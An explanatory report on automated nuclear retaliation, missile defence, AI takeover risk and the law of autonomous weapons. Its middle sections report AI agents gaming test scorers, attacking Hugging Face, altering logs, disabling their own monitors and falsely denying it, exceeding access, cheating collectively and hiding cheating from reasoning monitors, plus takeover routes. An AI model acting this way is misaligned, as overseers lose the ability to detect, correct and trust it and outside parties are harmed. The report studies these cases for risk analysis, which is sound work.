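No government is known to have made a fully automated nuclear threat, so researchers have had to study hypothetical ones. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

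In one version, people in Russia control the launch. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions say that British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and the second adds that the automatic system is on.

In the two public surveys, each person saw one of these versions. The second survey used milder wording, which left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The Members of Parliament (MPs) also had the milder wording, but saw both versions in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the human-controlled one.

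| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | about 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | higher | no clear difference |
| Support for defying the threat | lower | no clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | higher | no clear difference |

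Automation made the threat more believable to the public in both surveys, but only the first showed a clear drop in support for defying Russia. In that survey, 20% strongly opposed defiance when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it was not. Between 42% and 47% still supported defiance.

The MPs found the automated threat no more believable, yet were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference comes to about ten MPs. Automation's share of the effect also depends on how the answers are counted. The MPs had first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. Between that warning and the automated threat, the share of MPs who supported defiance fell by 13 points, and automation accounts for about two-thirds of the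 fall. On the full seven-point scale of answers, automation accounts for only about a third, and the rest comes from making the nuclear threat explicit.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". They want NATO countries to avoid automated launch systems because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation, but they worry that a state like Russia might be tempted to adopt them.

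The surveys measure how people respond to a threat they have been told is real, but a government would have to work out whether the machine existed. A rival is unlikely to share its source code, and if automated threats work, pretending to have a machine is cheaper and safer than building one. The scenario also involves a nuclear first strike in support of an invasion, whereas Perimeter would have retaliated for a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe even without a machine. The results are therefore weak evidence for Lowther and McGiffin's proposal.

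An MP filling in a questionnaire also has no intelligence briefing, no contact with allies and no cities at risk, and few MPs would ever take part in such a decision. Real leaders might give way sooner, or might hold out to avoid being seen to give way. Past crises are a poor guide because none involved an automated threat. This includes the Kargil War of 1999, which sceptics of nuclear blackmail cite because Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir and its nuclear weapons failed to make India accept the result. Payne's simulated crises don't show how real leaders would respond either, since the players were language models.

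The surveys also do not address whether a leader would hand the decision to retaliate to an automatic system. In the best-documented case, Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike but still did not adopt the automatic mode. Schelling's theory explains what they might have gained from it, but could not have predicted that they would turn it down.

### The race to automate

Even governments that dislike automatic retaliation might adopt it for fear of being left behind. In a simple game that shows how, two states, A and B, each choose whether to keep people in control or automate retaliation. The numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's number first.

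| | B keeps people in control | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps people in control, A does better by automating (4 instead of 3), because its threats become more believable. A also does better by automating if B automates (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both automate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept people in control. An agreement could prevent this if each side could check on the other. China and the United States have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, but Schwartz and Horowitz think a ban on automated launch might be impossible to verify.

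This result depends on the ranking of outcomes. If A would rather be the only state without an automatic system than have two such systems facing each other, the 1 and the 2 change places and the game becomes chicken. If B automates, A then does best by keeping people in control. Each state would still want to automate first, but would not want to automate once the other had.

A state whose submarines can survive a first strike can retaliate hours or days later, so automation gains it little and adds a risk of accidents. Keeping people in control can then be the better choice whatever the rival does. Schwartz and Horowitz consider stronger second-strike forces the surest protection for nuclear-armed states. But such forces remove only the defensive motive for automating retaliation. In their scenario, Russia wants to make a threat believable while it conquers a neighbour, which it could want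 however safe its submarines were. The protection would also weaken if AI helped navies find submarines, a possibility Schwartz and Horowitz mention.

The one historical test does not fit the race argument well, because the United States built no equivalent of Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin write that after learning of the system, the US used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If that is right, the US tried to reduce the fear that had led the Soviets to build Perimeter. But this is only one case, and Perimeter was secret for much of that time.

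Better warning might also slow a race by giving leaders more time, though how much more depends partly on geography. According to Podvig, Soviet satellites could independently confirm an attack but could not give leaders longer to decide, because the country had no radars far beyond its borders. Software can shorten the assessment but cannot lengthen the missile's flight time.

A system that makes its owner feel safer can also frighten a rival. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) describes US interest in using AI to predict launches and to support attacks on missiles still on the ground. In 2026 US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security leadership, which gives other governments a recent reason to fear attacks on their own leaders. Software that predicts an enemy's intentions can also be wrong. In the 1980s a Soviet program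 called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it mostly data that matched their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983.

### How missile defence affects rivals

A defence that would fail against a full attack could still stop most of a weakened retaliation. Suppose a country has 600 warheads, roughly China's present number, and a first strike would destroy 90% of them. A defence able to stop 50 warheads would let through only ten of the remaining 60, but 550 if the country fired all 600 first. O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons and missile defences together could make a first strike worthwhile.

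The country could respond by building more warheads. It would need 1,100 to get 60 through after the same first strike, so 50 interceptions would have led it to build 500 extra warheads. It could instead build weapons that avoid the defence, or plan to launch on warning, before the first strike landed. Launching on warning requires no extra warheads but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

The best evidence that missile defences prompt new weapons concerns weapons designed to avoid them. O'Brien notes that Putin has openly described Russia's new weapons as a way to penetrate defences. If that is why Russia built them, American defences helped to produce the weapons that led Lowther and McGiffin to propose automatic retaliation.

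Some evidence also suggests that defences lead rivals to build more weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says that the growth of both offensive and defensive weapons in the Cold War created the instability that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. China is on course for about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has reasons to expand besides missile defence, and nobody has shown how much of the growth is a response to such defences.

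The evidence that rivals will launch sooner is weaker. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking. In 2024, Russia extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that Russia probably still plans to wait for explosions before retaliating.

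Missile defence could also reduce the pressure to automate retaliation. The first stage of Golden Dome is supposed to protect national leaders from a surprise strike, and a president who expects to survive has less need for automatic retaliation. Rivals might tolerate a defence that covered only Washington and a few command posts, because they could still retaliate against other cities, but they are less likely to tolerate thousands of interceptors in orbit.

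A rival cares who approves each shot only because that affects how many of its warheads the defence would stop. Interceptors in orbit can counter more missiles if they fire immediately than if they wait for a person's approval. So automatic interception can be the right choice against an incoming warhead and still give a rival more reason to launch its missiles early.

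## Tests and incidents that bear on an AI takeover

So far the dangers have come from software that failed, people who misread it, or language models that played a game the way its rules encouraged. Some researchers fear a different danger, a permanent takeover by AI systems, which has never happened. The evidence consists of tests, incidents at AI companies and arguments about where they might lead. Nearly all the tests and incidents involve general-purpose models doing office work such as programming.

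### The argument in four steps

For a takeover to happen, an AI must be able to make and carry out a long plan, and its aims must differ from those of the people who run it. It must also have access to something powerful, and people must fail to notice what it is doing or fail to stop it.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of these conditions has a one in ten chance of holding once the earlier ones hold. The chance that a given AI system takes over is then 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 systems each carry that risk independently, the chance that at least one of them takes over is

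1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

But copies of one model are not independent, because they share the same training and probably the same flaws. If all 1,000 always behaved alike, the chance of any turning on their operators would fall back to 1 in 10,000, but they would all do it together. Judging each condition separately can also easily make the estimate too low. A more capable AI is better at gaining access and at hiding what it does, so the later conditions become more likely once the first one holds.

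### Three routes to a takeover

Armed forces could give an AI control of weapons that it then uses against their wishes. An AI outside the armed forces could break into their systems. Or people could keep the formal authority to decide but gradually stop exercising it, until they could no longer take back control.

| | AI in charge of weapons | Break-in from outside | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|
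| Ability the AI needs | Enough to run the weapons | Very high | Enough to give useful advice |
| Aims that differ from its operators' | Necessary | Necessary | Not necessary |
| How it gets access | Armed forces grant it | It defeats their security | Armed forces grant it a little at a time |
| What people fail to notice | Warning signs in tests | The intrusion | That they have stopped judging for themselves |

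### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident most relevant to a break-in happened in July 2026, during a test by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how agents working on cybersecurity problems got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. Of those agents, 700 joined the attack.

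The agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. According to METR and Redwood, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look honest. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* adds that the scorer never checked how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack did not even help them cheat. In pursuit of a test score, the agents broke into another company and tried to falsify the records of what they had done, though nothing in these accounts suggests that they sought power for its own sake.

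OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a problem that might be impossible. Of the problems they discussed, 93% came from the hardest 22%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes one explanation from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio: models learn by trial and error to earn a reward, and a scoring program that misses a cheat rewards it as if the work were honest.

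A short calculation shows why impossible problems are a special case. Suppose an honest attempt at one earns nothing. A cheat earns 1 if the scorer misses it and loses k if the scorer catches it, which happens with probability d. Cheating then pays on average if

(1 − d) − k × d > 0, which rearranges to d < 1/(1 + k).

If the penalty is as large as the reward, the scorer must catch at least half the cheats to remove the average gain from cheating. If the penalty is nine times as large, catching one in ten is enough. But penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models against a monitor that read their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

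OpenAI was slow to notice the attack, which peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected. OpenAI did not find evidence until 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The investigators found that three to six agents had briefly considered alerting a human, but none did.

Some of the facts are reassuring. The models were running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, and their attempts to alter their logs mostly failed, which helped investigators reconstruct what happened. But the investigators used an OpenAI model to help read the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

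Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has in mind a route through the AI company itself, in which agents would keep hidden copies of themselves running there, draw newer models into the group and weaken the company's security. She thought that within six months agents would probably be capable of setting this up. This is plausible, because in July the agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. But her 50% is an impression of how close the incident came to a takeover, not a probability, and nobody knows how hard the rest would be. It would include keeping control of a company whose staff were by then looking for the agents.

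### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, each agent considered whether the action was ethical and then found a reason to go ahead. The agent that used the wallet reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". This matters for weapons because rules of engagement also contain terms that someone has to interpret, such as "hostile act".

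All six cases that OpenAI published in September occurred in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Two cases from October occurred in internal programming work. On 3 October an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. On 6 October OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's monitor while copying the design of a different project. The agent then told the programmer that it had not removed the monitor.

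OpenAI thinks its agents' disabling of their own monitoring could be "benign" over-persistence but has no "satisfying explanation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. The company has also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

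An experiment could help show whether the agents are merely too literal or tend to evade monitoring. If they are merely too literal, they should remove a monitor about as often as any other part that gets in the way of an instruction. If they remove monitors more often, they probably have some tendency to evade them. OpenAI says it is developing tests for such a tendency. The false denial is harder to explain as eagerness to follow instructions, although models also misreport their own work by mistake. For someone supervising a weapon, the monitor would be off in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause, because clearer instructions could stop agents from being too literal but wouldn't stop evasion.

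Other companies have similar problems. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases that Anthropic reported about three of its own models, and leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. METR warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much worse cases. Readers cannot use the counts to rank the companies, because a more open company has a longer list. The counts also omit the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so outsiders cannot work out how often agents misbehave.

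It is uncertain how well these cases transfer to weapons. An office agent often has internet access and a wide choice of tools, and engineers could restrict both far more for a military agent. But a military agent might also behave worse, since there are few real attacks to train it on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the nearest test, a 2025 experiment in which 12 language models were put through simulations and sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. This is evidence about obedience as well as escalation, but the scenario was made up, so, as with the crisis games, it is hard to judge what a model would do outside it.

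### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

An armed force that used agents would probably use many of them together. Sumer Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied how agents affect one another in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway.

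When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read a shared record of each other's work. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

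Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. The reviewer and the agents were the same model, so the model could recognise cheating in another agent's code and still do it. Where a cheat had been accepted, a note that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%.

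Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment with no labels on the work, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

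The planted cheater cannot account for most of that 11%. Vaid measured 191 agents in each network, and at most six of them, or 3%, could see the cheater's work. A follow-up experiment suggests another cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The evidence of spread through whole networks therefore comes from a single programming problem, whereas many comparisons support the effect of seeing one accepted cheat.

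The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so nobody should assume one company's agents are immune.

### Networks of military agents

The experiments involved programming, so they apply most directly to agents that write or check software for weapons. If an agent fitted a fire-control program to its tests, the program would pass them all but could fail against a real missile. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests. For missile defence, these tests could use recordings of real launches that people keep where no agent can read them.

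The results apply less directly to agents that help to run a defence, but they still suggest a danger. Suppose a rule allows automatic fire only if two independent sensors confirm a launch, and a different agent checks each one. An agent that cannot get a clear reading in time might copy its teammate's answer to complete the task. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, copying would raise the rate of false confirmations from one day in a million to one day in 1,000. If the shared record showed the copied answer as accepted, other agents might do the same.

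Both Vaid's experiments and the July attack involved tasks that agents could not finish honestly. Stopping an attack with more missiles than the defence can handle would be another such task. Designers could make it acceptable for software to report that it cannot identify an object or stop a missile. They could then test whether it does so when the record shows other agents claiming success. They could also stop agents from reading each other's work, though the agents would then coordinate somewhat less well.

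This cheating is far from a takeover, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power over anyone. The experiments bear on the argument because they show that how a model behaves on its own can be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group, and that catching one agent may not stop the others.

### What a hostile AI could do with nuclear weapons

In 2025, RAND examined whether AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme outcome of a takeover. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using scenarios involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

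The RAND team concluded that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, it would probably not kill everyone. People are too numerous and too spread out, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The team thought that disease and industrial greenhouse gases could, with great difficulty, come closer to killing everyone. It also cautioned, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that a capable adversary might use several methods together.

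Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to cause human extinction: adopt that objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going after society collapsed.

A takeover requires much less than extinction. Vermeer calls an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic". An AI that could credibly threaten even one city might coerce a government without firing anything. But his last condition counts against nuclear use, because an AI runs on data centres and power stations that people build and repair. Until it could manage without those people, a nuclear war would destroy what it depends on.

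An AI might be able to cause a launch without controlling a launch system. In 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens by mistake and looked real enough that fighters were sent into the air. A hostile AI that could alter a warning display might try to persuade a leader to order a launch. Officers in 1979 checked the sensors directly, but that would not help if they could reach the sensors only through software the AI could also alter.

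### Whether isolation and crews would stop it

Sceptics reply that nuclear weapons are on separate networks and that people must physically act to launch them. These are serious obstacles to a break-in. An agent's escape from a company's test environment does not show that it could get into a network with no outside connection, let alone carry out the physical steps of a launch.

But this protection depends partly on policy, which can change. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a strategy for linking its forces in one command network, with AI helping to interpret the data. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, one of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the network. Attackers are also improving. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity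 risk.

Crews protect missile silos and submarines, but an interceptor in orbit has no crew and takes its orders by radio, so anyone who could send a valid order could fire it. It could not destroy a city, but a weapon that can hit a rising rocket could presumably also hit a low satellite, and the loss of a warning satellite might start a war. Designers could give people on the ground a switch that disarms the interceptors without going through the software that fires them. An AI agent that removed its own monitor would then still be unable to remove the switch.

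### Whether narrow systems could turn on their operators

A program that assigns interceptors to missiles minimises a sum. It has no model of its operators and no plan they could obstruct. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a similar distinction. They call something a "system" if it pursues goals and an "entity" if it can set them, and would count only the more autonomous kinds of AI as entities. On this view, the takeover argument hardly applies to Patriot, the Phalanx gun or a classifier that recognises a missile's exhaust, though such systems can still kill the wrong people.

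This seems right for the interception itself, but it is less reassuring about the organisation around the weapon. A general-purpose agent there might write the narrow program, update it or advise when to let it fire without approval. The takeover argument then applies to the agent, and armed forces would have to check its work before it reached the weapon. Checking that work is easier than supervising each shot, because the checkers can take weeks over it.

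### Whether a takeover would need weapons at all

Cotra's takeover scenario goes through a company and involves no weapon. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagines another possible route, "self-sovereign" agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. A rule that people must approve every shot would not prevent a takeover that happened in either of these ways.

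The rule could still limit what happened next. A government that controls its own forces can seize a data centre or cut off its electricity. It might lose that option if its forces relied on models from the company the AI had taken over, since an altered model could reach them as a routine update. This is a reason for armed forces to test each version themselves, keep an older one ready and be able to fight without either version.

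Testing cannot establish that an AI model is free of harmful tendencies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares the problem with verifying a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but there is no comparable measurement for AI models. Researchers are trying to interpret models' inner workings, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to convince experts in general, let alone a rival government.

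### Gradual loss of control

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway. People can lose control without any AI gaining it. To keep control, people must be able to change goals, sense what is happening, decide and act. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates or machines whose goals fit their own.

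By this definition, control depends on who is meant to have it and over what. Suppose a government wants to protect a city, but an interceptor would arrive too late if an officer had to approve it first. Automatic fire then gives the government more control over whether the city is protected, although the officer has less control over the shot. By contrast, a president who must personally order a nuclear launch has formal control, but if he cannot judge the warning or the advice he receives, he may be unable to ensure that he retaliates only against a real attack, as he intends.

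AI can weaken human control at several points. Software that sorts and summarises data affects what officers know. After years of good advice from a system, officers can come to trust it too much, which is called automation bias, and they lose skills they no longer practise. A government may also want to change its goals but have spent too much on a system to replace it. Chin and colleagues add that a panicky effort to regain control can do more harm than the original failure. In their example, an AI system that watches a border becomes unreliable, the government sends troops to replace it, and the neighbouring country mistakes this for an attack.

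They also cite Kulveit and colleagues (2025) on a longer-term risk. As AI takes over more of the work, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, until people could no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This could happen without any single decision that looked like giving up control.

A handover becomes a takeover only if people cannot reverse it, and so far they usually can, which weakens the argument. In December 2025 an AI agent deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud computing system, causing an outage that ended after more than 13 hours. No armed force is known to have permanently lost control of its weapons to software. In 2003 US commanders took away the automated Patriot air defence system's freedom to fire within days of the second shooting. They could do so partly because other forces could manage without it.

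Armed forces could measure how much control has passed from officers to software. An officer who approves 1,000 recommendations in a row may have excellent software or may have stopped checking, and the approvals look the same in both cases. In exercises with the weapons disconnected, trainers could mix 20 wrong recommendations in with the right ones. An officer who normally catches four errors out of five should refuse about 16 of them. If most officers refuse only one or two, the software is in practice making the decisions. A unit could also work one shift a month without the software. If its commander is afraid to allow that, the refusal is itself some evidence that the unit depends on the software.

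## Legal and moral arguments for human control, and the rules adopted

An officer who approves a program's recommendations without checking them may be breaking the law as well as losing control. The law of war places duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets these duties out most fully. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding.

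### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

Distinction means aiming attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or at soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

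Critics think software will fail at distinction, proportionality and precaution. Telling a fighter from a civilian often means guessing what someone intends. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues that computers compare patterns of pixels without understanding what they see. Proportionality has no agreed unit for weighing the military value of destroying a bridge against the harm to people living beside it. Precaution requires noticing that a situation has changed, perhaps in a way no programmer thought of.

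The usual reply is that these duties bind people and states, not weapons. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area must judge beforehand whether its attacks there will be lawful. The weapon need not weigh civilian lives if the commander picks a place and time in which that judgement will still hold when it attacks.

How long that judgement stays good can be worked out roughly. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, on average once every five hours. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours is

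1 − e^(−t/5).

The chance is about 6% for a weapon that searches for 20 minutes and about 80% for one that searches for eight hours, at which point the commander's judgement is little more than a guess. The International Committee of the Red Cross has therefore recommended limits on how long and how widely such weapons may operate. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict.

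### Who answers for a machine's mistake

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked who could justly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. He argued that programmers cannot foresee everything a learning machine will do, and may have warned the buyer of that. The commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow compared such a weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too young to bear the blame. He concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because in a just war somebody must be responsible for each death.

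Ramos's own mistake shows the kind of responsibility he and Sparrow want to preserve. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Ramos accepts that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the error, so his story is better evidence about responsibility than about accuracy.

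A government could try to close the gap in responsibility with a rule that whoever switches the weapon on answers for what it does. Sparrow objects that this blames people for things they could not control. Something similar happened with Patriot in 2003, when an Army board wanted to reprimand a director who had probably not known that his order would fire an interceptor. Patriot followed fixed rules. A learned system could make the problem worse, because investigators may be unable to find out why it chose a target.

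Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that anyone is punished, either. The Navy did not discipline Captain Rogers for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without accepting legal liability. A state can compensate victims whether a person or a program fired, so the gap in accountability concerns individual blame. Those who think individual blame is what deters soldiers from crimes will consider compensation a poor substitute.

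### The dignity argument

Some critics would object to letting a machine decide to kill even if it never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should come from a person who can grasp what it means to take a life. On this view, a weapon that kills people because they match a pattern treats them as objects, even if they are lawful targets.

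One objection is that war already kills people without anyone considering them individually, as when an artillery crew fires at map coordinates or someone steps on a landmine. Defenders of the argument can answer that many countries banned anti-personnel mines partly for that reason, and that a person chose the artillery crew's coordinates. A harder objection is that if an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would, insisting on human decisions would mean accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of how the decision is made. Whether dignity justifies those deaths is a moral question that weapons tests cannot settle.

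### Whether machines might obey the law better

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, doubts that people set a high standard of conduct in war, because frightened, exhausted or vengeful soldiers commit crimes. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until its target is more certain. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that blocks an attack unless it satisfies rules taken from the law of war.

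Arkin's argument is about what machines could do, and he has supported a moratorium until they can do it. A governor also needs to know whether the person in view is a civilian, and critics think it will fail at this step. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that AI can fail suddenly outside its training conditions, as when a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

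Part of the advantage Arkin claims for autonomous weapons comes from taking people out of danger, which remote control also does. A drone operator thousands of kilometres away has no need to shoot in self-defence. The case for letting the machine decide is therefore strongest where jamming cuts off the operator or there is no time to consult them.

### When the target is a missile

Most of these arguments are weaker when the target is a missile, because nobody is aboard. A missile cannot surrender, and destroying it does not offend anyone's dignity. Even Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse them.

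The law still applies to missile defence, because Additional Protocol I counts violence in defence as an attack. Distinction here means telling a missile from an airliner or a space launch. Proportionality covers the people below, such as those hurt by a Patriot interceptor in Bahrain in March 2026. It will nearly always permit a shot at a warhead heading for a city, but it might not permit one at a cheap drone that would have landed in a field. If a system shoots down an aircraft by mistake, the responsibility gap is as wide as in a ground attack.

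Boost-phase interception raises another legal problem, because the shot may come before a war has begun. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. If a state shot down a rocket over China that turned out to be launching a satellite, it would have used force without that justification. Human approval would not change this unless the person had evidence that the software lacked.

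The moral arguments apply in part to attacks on satellites. Satellites have no crew, but civilians may depend on them for navigation or communication, and someone has to weigh that harm. The arguments apply in full to nuclear retaliation, which could kill millions of people. A human decision would not by itself make such a strike lawful, but it would mean that someone could still decide against it.

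### The Pentagon's directive

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. If the Pentagon has finished the update, it does not appear to have published it.

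Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Designers must make sure that a weapon finishes its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch criticised the waivers and the ambiguity of key terms.

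Even senior officers have misread the policy. In 2021 a colonel who set requirements for defences against drones said that it required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". His mistake was about interception, where the case for automatic fire is strongest.

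The directive also does not cover cyber weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This gap matters for satellites because an AI agent that shut down a satellite's ground terminals, as Russian hackers did to Viasat in 2022, would fall under other policies.

Congress may soon add detail to these rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would require the Pentagon to give operators a way to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. The database could record the mistaken shots that operators prevent, which nobody now counts. But the Pentagon's testing office would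 have to check the weapons, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress had not passed a final version of the act by early December.

The committee took most of its text from a bill by Senators Coons and Reed. The version published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) sorts weapons into two levels by how much harm a failure could do, with level 2 for moderate to high risk to human life. The levels, like the firing rule, take account of F, the harm of firing by mistake, but they leave out M, the harm of holding fire. An interceptor positioned above crowded airspace to defend a city could therefore be placed at the same level as a drone that hunts people.

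### Rules on nuclear weapons

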